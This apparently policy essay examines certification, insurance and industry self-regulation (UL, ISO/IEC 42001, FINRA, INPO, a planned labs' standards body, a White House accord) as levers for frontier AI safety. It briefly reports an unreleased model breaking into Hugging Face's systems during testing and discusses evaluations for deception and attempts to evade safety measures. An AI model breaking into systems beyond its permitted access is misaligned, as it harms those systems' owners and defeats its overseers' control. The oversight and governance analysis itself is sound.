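Insurers have a more direct interest in safety than most customers, because they pay when something goes wrong. In 1893 fire insurers had William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, examine the wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. Electric light was new, and nobody could easily tell a safe fitting from a dangerous one. Merrill opened a small testing laboratory with the insurers' money the following year, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories, now UL.

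An insurer could charge more to cover a building with untested equipment, or refuse to cover it. Owners therefore wanted equipment that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had tested, and manufacturers submitted their products to get its label. Insurers also backed a national electrical code, which cities later wrote into their building rules, so inspectors began looking for the label too.

This arrangement was well suited to electrical fires. They were common enough for insurers to learn their causes, and a laboratory could test a switch or a fire door repeatedly. The precautions that protected the insured building also protected the neighbours, who had no contract with the insurer.

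### When certification pays

A simple condition captures much of what these cases have in common. Let *s* be the share of a firm's revenue that comes from buyers who insist on a certificate, *R* its annual revenue, *m* its profit margin on those sales and *C* the yearly cost of complying. The firm should certify when

*s* × *R* × *m* > *C*

The left side is the profit the firm would lose without those buyers. In an invented example, four firms, A to D, each have a 20% margin and would pay $300,000 a year to comply. A government agency that requires the certificate buys 10% of A's output and 5% of B's. Each firm that certifies then demands the same of its own suppliers, as European firms did with ISO 9000. A buys 25% of B's output, 10% of C's and 2% of D's, while B buys 30% of C's and 3% of D's.

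| Invented firm | Revenue | Profit at risk at the start | After A certifies | After B certifies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $800,000 | – | – | Certifies first |
| B | $10 million | $100,000 | $600,000 | – | Certifies second |
| C | $6 million | $0 | $120,000 | $480,000 | Certifies third |
| D | $20 million | $0 | $80,000 | $200,000 | Stays out |

C certifies although the agency buys nothing from it. D is larger than B and C but sells mostly to people who never ask about certificates, and it would certify only if at least 7.5% of its revenue depended on a certificate. A fairly small change in one buyer's orders can decide whether a standard spreads. If the agency bought 3% of A's output instead of 10%, A would have $240,000 at risk and would not certify, and neither would anyone else.

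The condition leaves out customers a firm might gain through a certificate. It also assumes that the buyers would leave. A buyer's threat to leave is believable if other suppliers have the certificate or could get it quickly, but less believable when there are only three or four suppliers and none of them is certified.

Whether buyers can get a frontier lab to adopt a standard depends heavily on what the standard requires. Suppose a hypothetical lab has $20 billion in annual revenue and a 50% margin. If a management certificate costs $5 million a year, certification is worthwhile once the lab would otherwise lose buyers who account for just 0.05% of its revenue. If a stricter standard delayed a new model at a cost of $3 billion, those buyers would have to account for 30%. Ordinary customers can probably get labs to document their risk management, but they would have to be unusually united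 to make a lab stop training.

### The certificate the labs already hold

So far, the labs have behaved as one would expect if certification were cheap. By 2026 Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. She calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark" and says it gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. Her list of certified companies does not show how many of those customers they would have lost without a certificate.

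To pass, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to ICC, it must also assess the likely impact of high-risk systems on people. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a separate standard for the auditors. In January 2026, BSI became the first certifier accredited under UKAS's scheme.

The standard sets no capability thresholds and requires no minimum score on any test of dangerous abilities. A certified company could still release a model that helps people make weapons, provided it had followed its documented process for deciding to do so. Large technology companies have also certified only parts of their AI operations, so a buyer needs to check whether a certificate covers the development of new models or just the service on sale.

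Buyers may soon ask for a second, European certificate. In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC published their quality management standard for high-risk systems under the AI Act, and it will carry a presumption of conformity once the Commission formally recognises it. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. In the adoption condition, *C* is roughly the same for small and large vendors, but *R* is much smaller for small ones.

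### Insurance for AI agents

A San Francisco start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is trying to repeat UL's history. It launched publicly in July 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or handling refunds. An agent has to pass an audit that includes attempts to make it misbehave, and the result helps insurers decide whether to cover losses the agent causes and at what price.

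AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to testing a product. It covers security, privacy, reliability and harmful output. It also gives businesses a financial reason to meet it, because cautious customers may refuse to use an uninsured agent. Some large insurers have moved to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, which could push more businesses towards specialist cover of this kind.

Insurers are likely to be good at spotting frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an AI agent that leaks customer records or promises refunds the company does not owe. They can count the claims and adjust the price. But they have no claims record for an AI-assisted pandemic, and the damage could exceed an insurer's total assets. Any sensible policy would cap the payout, so the insurer would gain nothing from precautions that only reduce losses above the cap.

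Insurance does more to prevent catastrophes when the same faults also cause ordinary insured losses. Better wiring protected both the insured building and the one next door. Better monitoring of AI agents might prevent both a leaked database and a serious cyberattack. But an insurer covering a software company's AI agent that handles refunds has no reason to require a safeguard against designing pathogens, because it would do little to reduce claims.

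### Governments as customers

As a buyer, a government can ask for precautions that benefit others. Governments have also used certification in purchasing before. In the mid-1990s the American defence and energy departments, NASA and other agencies decided to accept ISO 9000 certification from their suppliers, and Guler and colleagues note that many governments went further and required it. For years the Pentagon relied largely on contractors' own assurances about their cybersecurity, but in late 2025 it began phasing in a rule that requires some of them to get an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

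The ICC wants governments to require existing standards when they buy AI instead of inventing their own technical requirements. Its members would benefit from having fewer rules to follow, but the argument is sound within limits, because tender documents reach small suppliers that have never heard of a standards committee.

Direct purchases give governments less power over a frontier lab than over a defence contractor. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, the full amount would have been less than 2% of that year's revenue, which was above $10 billion. A contract of that size is large enough to justify getting a management certificate, but far too small to pay for a long delay to a release. A government would have more influence if it also required its contractors to use only certified models, because banks,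 consultancies and arms manufacturers would then demand certification from the labs too.

Public buyers may also put other priorities ahead of safety. A defence ministry in a hurry may prefer the most capable model to the most cautious one, and it may waive its own requirement because there are so few suppliers.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Even demanding customers usually ask only about the product they are buying. A hospital wants to know whether a model protects patient data and gives reliable answers. It has much less reason to ask whether the developer could lose control of another model, still in training, that the hospital will never use. A certificate for a finished product would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in 2026.

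The people who would suffer most from a catastrophe may not be the lab's customers, which makes this externality harder to correct than the one MacCarthy describes in card payments. The banks that lost money to fraud belonged to the same networks as the merchants who leaked the data, and they could change the contracts. Someone who falls ill in an engineered epidemic has no contract with the lab whose model helped design the pathogen.

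Buyers could widen their demands to cover the whole lab, including its security, internal use of AI and tests during training. Some have a selfish reason to do so, because a business that has built its operations on one lab's model would suffer if a serious accident led a government to shut that lab down. But everyone would benefit from a clause that one buyer had negotiated at its own expense, so most buyers will probably leave it to somebody else.

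### Cloud providers and chip suppliers

Companies that supply computing power are better placed to ask about training because they deal with a lab before it has a product to sell. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers labs use to train and run their models, and they sell access to other companies' models. Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips. Any of them could copy the card networks by putting a safety standard into its contracts, requiring an annual assessment and cutting off a developer that failed. A lab might depend on a cloud provider as much as a shop depends on Visa.

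Each of these suppliers has reasons to hesitate. Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so a rival would suspect them of using the standard against it, and a joint refusal to supply could break competition law. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would lose money by enforcing the standard against those companies. Developers can also avoid these cloud providers. xAI has built its own data centres, and Chinese labs can turn to domestic chips. Nvidia could reach some developers that the cloud providers cannot, but it has little control over its chips after selling them.

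The card companies also had a stronger motive than cloud providers do. Their member banks paid for fraud, so preventing leaks saved them money, whereas a cloud provider that turns away a careless lab loses a large customer. The banks' motive came partly from American law, which had limited what cardholders could lose to fraud decades before Visa and MasterCard wrote their security rules. MacCarthy concludes that governments can have an "extraordinarily powerful effect" by deciding who is liable. A law that made cloud providers pay for part of the damage caused by models trained on their machines would give them a similar reason to send in assessors, but also a reason to oppose the law.

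## The labs' plan for a self-regulatory body and the White House Accord

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning an organisation to write common safety standards, and six companies promised the White House that they would adopt safety controls and hire outside auditors. Both schemes are voluntary. Visa and Mastercard could enforce a security standard because banks around the world had already signed contracts with them. The frontier labs belong to no such network. American stockbrokers and nuclear operators have regulated themselves for decades, but a federal agency backs each industry's self-regulatory body.

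### The proposals of summer 2026

In June the American government dealt with frontier models one at a time. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing Sol. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By early July officials were also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

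On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body with federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Industry would probably pay most of the cost, which would be high because the body would need scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

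The body would first choose benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety measures. Labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It might update the tests every quarter, far faster than ISO could.

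Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis also thought the body could co-ordinate a slowdown among the labs if the risks became serious enough.

However, a review just before release would miss some of the danger. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and still in testing. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would only encourage internal security and staff vetting as good practice.

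Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. Claims Journal, which carried the story, adds that the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would supervise it.

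Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's proposal. But the heads of the other two leading labs favoured models of their own, Amodei a federal agency and Altman an international forum. Congress would have to create the agency but could give it legal powers from the start. An international forum could include other countries immediately, but it would depend on each of them to enforce its agreements.

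### What the three labs are planning

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Stan reports that it stalled because it lacked support inside the administration. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the cabinet as "fiercely divided" over AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

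李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed account in Chinese, attributes the delay to public objections from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. If so, the labs turned to self-regulation only after they had asked for a body with federal involvement and failed to get one.

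On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to co-ordinate on testing and auditing. The three labs were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Unnamed people told The Information for its report of 24 September that the body would be called the "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", was planned to launch by early 2027 and would have no government oversight. The companies could still change any of these details.

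Under the reported plan, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the labs' existing voluntary commitments into more specific standards of practice and set the qualifications required of auditors of models and labs.

Turning commitments into standards would take the same kind of drafting as the clause for OpenAI's cyber threshold. The authority would write the standards and decide who may audit against them, as the card companies' council does. That is quicker than leaving accreditation to a separate body, but it would give the labs influence over their auditors.

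The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but the working group has not decided who can join or who must take part. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably avoid the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to their models later if they became capable enough. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel".

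The group is also debating whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has enough resources and want to add more tests to CAISI's. Nobody has explained publicly how the two would divide the work, or what the authority could do to a lab that failed.

The labs seem to want people with political standing. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. The list for senior posts also included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits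 on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people named had not heard from the group.

Three years earlier the same companies and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum, which also aimed to develop safety standards. The new authority is supposed to have more power to act on such standards. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

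### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the text as two pages long, including a page of signatures.

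It sets out four layers of control. A company should first monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find. An outside auditor should then assess the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved. Listed American companies control their financial reporting in much the same way, but the law requires them to.

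The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text acknowledges that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

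A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders is building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The task force told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. A lab with a serious incident could end up reporting it to this task force, to state authorities in New York and California, and to the labs' own authority, perhaps under different definitions and deadlines.

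The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the five that the companies then accepted:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
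| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Because the standards are internal, six auditors could apply six different sets. The audits have no deadline, so a company could meet every listed date before an auditor had reported anything.

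Even so, the accord is further along than the labs' authority. It has a published text, dates and six signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a new regulator. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", but a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have broken a specific public promise to the president. The planned authority could supply the common standard that the accord lacks, but Meta and Nvidia would have to accept a text from an organisation that three other companies had designed.

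### How FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private, industry-funded non-profit that oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

With narrow exceptions, a firm that wants to buy and sell securities for the public has to join FINRA, which writes rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they may recommend to a customer. FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it, although some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

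FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its lawyers bring cases against those that break the rules. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. It can also suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. A firm can appeal a decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

| Feature | FINRA | The labs' planned authority, as reported |
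|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided, and no law would require it |
| Approval of rules | The SEC, in most cases before a rule takes effect | No government oversight |
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Outside testers and auditors, and possibly its own tests |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No published powers |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then the courts | No published procedure |
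| Board | More public governors than industry ones | No published rule |

So far the planned authority has little in common with FINRA beyond being a private body that an industry sets up to write its own rules. Most importantly, it lacks compulsory membership, which FINRA's penalties depend on. A broker pays a fine because it would otherwise have to close, whereas an AI developer could resign from a voluntary authority and keep selling its models.

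The labs could write penalties into a contract among themselves, as the card companies did with banks. A member might leave a large deposit with the authority and lose it after a serious breach. But the card companies could also withhold something merchants needed, while the three labs have nothing comparable to withhold from Meta or xAI.

Copying FINRA more fully would raise a legal problem. In a 2024 case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. American constitutional law limits the government power that a private body may exercise without supervision, so if Congress made labs join a private AI regulator, a government agency would have to be able to review its decisions. The SEC can judge whether a broker cheated a customer, but it would need new staff to judge whether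 a model had failed a test for biological weapons.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

Nuclear power may be a better guide than stockbroking, since its worst accidents can harm people who were never customers. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined.

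About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. The team spends around two weeks watching the plant's staff work, interviewing them and comparing what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

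The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the operators' position after Three Mile Island. They knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so well-run companies had a selfish reason to put pressure on badly run ones.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums. The same arrangement would solve part of the problem with insuring against AI disasters, because an insurer could charge labs more for poor safety practices without waiting for claims.

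INPO also has a regulator behind it. In the 1980s its inspectors repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the plant's owner did little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, and the top executives left the following year. Peer pressure had much more effect once the company needed the regulator's permission to restart.

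American reactors improved a great deal after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years and every operator had joined INPO, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Later, selling reactors to independent power companies and consolidating their ownership also raised performance by about 10%, according to a 2012 study by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram. Neither INPO nor the regulator noticed in time that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the hole in 2002, it went almost all the way through.

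A disaster involving one frontier lab's model could bring harsh regulation on all the labs, which may be one reason why three fierce competitors are talking. But they would find it much harder to inspect one another than American utilities did in the 1980s. Most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from one had few commercial secrets to steal from another. An Anthropic researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn things worth billions of dollars, so the inspectors would have to be people who did not go back to work for a competitor.

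The labs have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission either. The export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline show that the government can act forcefully, but it had not published a rule specifying what would trigger them. Without written rules, peer reviewers could hardly warn a lab that it was close to breaking one.

The presidential commission on the 2010 BP oil spill recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but insisted that it should supplement government regulation and could not replace it.

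### The case for a different design

A few days after Hassabis published his essay, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote a critique, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. The three specialists thought a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but they were more worried about how it would work than about what kind of organisation it would be.

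Their first concern was the body's independence. If AI companies pay their evaluators, the arrangement resembles that before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. FINRA's majority of public governors partly addresses this problem, but those governors can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the body's work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". The labs would fund shared testing equipment and software, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

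This is a better safeguard than counting board seats, because a company that pays for the laboratory would have no say in the pass mark. Its obvious weakness is that somebody else has to pay for the definitions. The critique does not name a funder, and an administration that could not agree on an executive order might be slow to provide the money.

A lab now decides for each release whether outsiders may examine it, usually under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator that will need permission again for the next release has a reason to soften its criticism. The critique proposes putting several years of funding and access into the same agreement, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw one of them. The access would include internal models that the lab has not released, which would fill the gap in Hassabis's 30-day review.

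Unlike brokerage inspections, AI evaluations could easily produce national security secrets. A report explaining how a model helped design a pathogen, for example, is itself dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to separate its findings from the start into public ratings, confidential reports for the lab and classified details. They also want a small group with security clearance to pass on threat intelligence without letting the government write the tests. Customers and foreign regulators would see only the public rating and would have to trust that the secret evidence supported it.

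Their last technical objection is that benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100%, and that a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. They recommend certifying a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring, and stating plainly that early results deserve only provisional confidence. Certifying processes fits the evidence from the labs' own frameworks, whose procedures are much easier to audit than their thresholds. Provisional results fit less well with the second stage of Hassabis's plan, because a government that used one to keep a model out of the American market would probably be sued and might lose.

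### Why start with industry anyway

None of these critics wanted to wait, and Nguyen and colleagues said the open questions were "not reasons to delay". They accepted that industry could fund and staff most of what was missing, but objected to letting the labs convene the process by themselves. They proposed that a small coalition, including a research institution with defence expertise, a civil-society group and specialists in measurement, design the body with the companies and the government.

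The practical argument for starting with the labs is strong. They employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and they already have the models and the computers. The draft executive order made no progress, whereas nuclear operators set up INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island because they didn't have to wait for Congress.

FINRA's predecessor grew out of a voluntary group. In 1933 investment bankers wrote a code of fair practice under a federal recovery programme. The Supreme Court struck down the programme in 1935, but the bankers kept a voluntary organisation going without legal powers. Congress passed a law in 1938 that let such associations register with the SEC, and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. Its members could give each other discounts that they refused to outsiders, which made it expensive to stay out. Congress did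 not make membership compulsory for almost all securities dealers until 1983.

Frontier AI probably can't wait 44 years for that last step, as stockbroking could, and a voluntary body might even delay it if legislators treated the body as a reason to leave the industry alone. Hassabis tried to avoid this by making formal rules the next stage of his plan. The authority that the three labs are reportedly planning has no such stage, at least in public, and the accord mentions future laws only as a possibility. Setting a date for Congress or an agency to review the authority would be an easy improvement.

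Some of the authority's tasks also suit a voluntary start better than others. Common rules for reporting incidents would be useful even if only three labs followed them, since each could learn from the others' failures. Auditor qualifications would be useful too, especially since Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A common threshold for stopping training would be harder to start voluntarily, because a lab that stopped while Meta and xAI carried on would be at a large disadvantage. Anthropic's current policy already makes its promises to delay depend on its competitors.

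### Taking an American standard abroad

The most direct way to spread the rules would be to close the American market to models that failed the tests. Hassabis suggested that his framework could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin", both open and closed. A French or Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then have to submit its model for testing, and it might find it easier to meet the same standard everywhere. Closing the market would require American law, because three companies can't keep a competitor out of the country themselves, and competition law would probably stop them from trying.

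Without such a law, the authority's rules would reach other countries mainly through its members. Any rule about how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train or protect a model would also benefit people abroad. But it would not apply to Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 model appeared three days after Hassabis's essay and rivalled more expensive American systems. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed the Chinese advance partly on Americans' calls for government approval of models. As foreign models become more capable, it will be harder to persuade American companies to accept strict rules that their foreign competitors can ignore.

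Some foreign governments want common rules, though not necessarily American ones. Stan reports that on 22 September the EU and 21 national governments called for international oversight of the most advanced models. The next day Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. OpenAI has also urged Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI systems.

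The nuclear operators spread INPO's methods abroad without asking foreigners to join an American organisation. But it took a second and much worse accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, to bring operators from around the world together. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. Soviet operators began to exchange visits with Western engineers through a body that was as much theirs as anyone else's.

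The labs' authority could follow that example by helping to found sister organisations in Europe and Asia, or it could submit its standards to ISO through the procedure for consortia. Its rules for auditors would probably be the easiest for other countries to adopt. A regulator in Brussels or Seoul might not want American companies to decide how safe a model must be, but it could accept a report from a well-qualified auditor and still apply its own thresholds.

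## Whether certified firms behave better

The British government says that organisations with its basic cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The certificate may have reduced claims, but organisations that get one probably cared about security already and might have made few claims without it. Researchers have tried to separate these two explanations in chemicals, forestry, hospitals and online shopping. Some certificates do seem to change what firms do, but in at least one case the certified firms were less trustworthy than those without the certificate.

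### Why a raw comparison misleads

The difference between certified and uncertified firms has two parts. The treatment effect is the change that certification causes. The selection effect is the difference that would exist anyway, because some kinds of firm are more likely to apply:

observed gap = treatment effect + selection effect

Suppose certified firms average four security incidents a year and uncertified firms average ten. If the certified firms would have averaged five without the certificate, it prevented one incident per firm each year. The other five incidents in the gap are due to the kind of firm that applies, since these firms would have had fewer incidents anyway.

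Certification can also attract worse firms, since a firm with something to hide may benefit most from being certified. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, called adverse selection, along with moral hazard, in which a firm joins a scheme and then makes little effort.

A customer choosing between two suppliers only needs to know which is safer, so the observed gap between certified and uncertified firms is useful whatever its cause. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know how much certification itself changes a firm's behavior, because careless firms will then have to get certified too.

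Researchers have several ways of estimating how certification affects firms' behavior. One is matching, which pairs each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record. This accounts for differences that researchers can measure, but not for others, such as a new manager who both takes safety seriously and applies for the certificate.

A before-and-after comparison follows the same firms over time, so permanent differences between firms don't affect it. But firms also improve for other reasons. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a South Korean study, found that 30-day deaths among heart attack and stroke patients fell after hospitals gained accreditation. Treatment for both conditions has been improving generally, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Many researchers therefore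 subtract the change among uncertified firms over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

An instrument makes certification more likely but affects the outcome in no other way. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) illustrates this with Dow Chemical. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining a pollution programme becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, and researchers can compare it with similar plants outside the programme. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

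### Programmes with little enforcement

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members said the programme lacked forceful enforcement.

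King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the plants' mandatory emissions reports to the federal government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some models more slowly. This slower improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, so they advised caution about concluding that the programme did harm.

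Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over those years, so a before-and-after study of members alone might well have made Responsible Care look successful.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used two sets of instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In an earlier manuscript covering fewer plants, they found increases of 7–9% in air pollution, and only in some models. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed the average reduction the programme was meant to bring.

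The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership led to roughly two thirds fewer accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. A likely reason is that a company loses workers, equipment and production in an explosion, whereas other people bear most of the harm from its pollution. Managers may have learned from the safety codes how to prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid.

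These findings describe the programme when companies assessed themselves. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* notes that from 2005 the programme required every member to get certified by an independent third party.

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, reviewed its applicants, but not very thoroughly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

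A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern held when he accounted for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address.

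TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. That may be true, but a certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still attract too many bad ones. A better objection is that some of the conduct SiteAdvisor penalised, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week, did not break TRUSTe's rules. Edelman tested whether the seal meant what a typical visitor would think it meant, and found that it did not.

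TRUSTe also rarely acted on complaints. It had received 3,416 since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. The FTC later accused it of skipping more than 1,000 annual checks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled in 2014.

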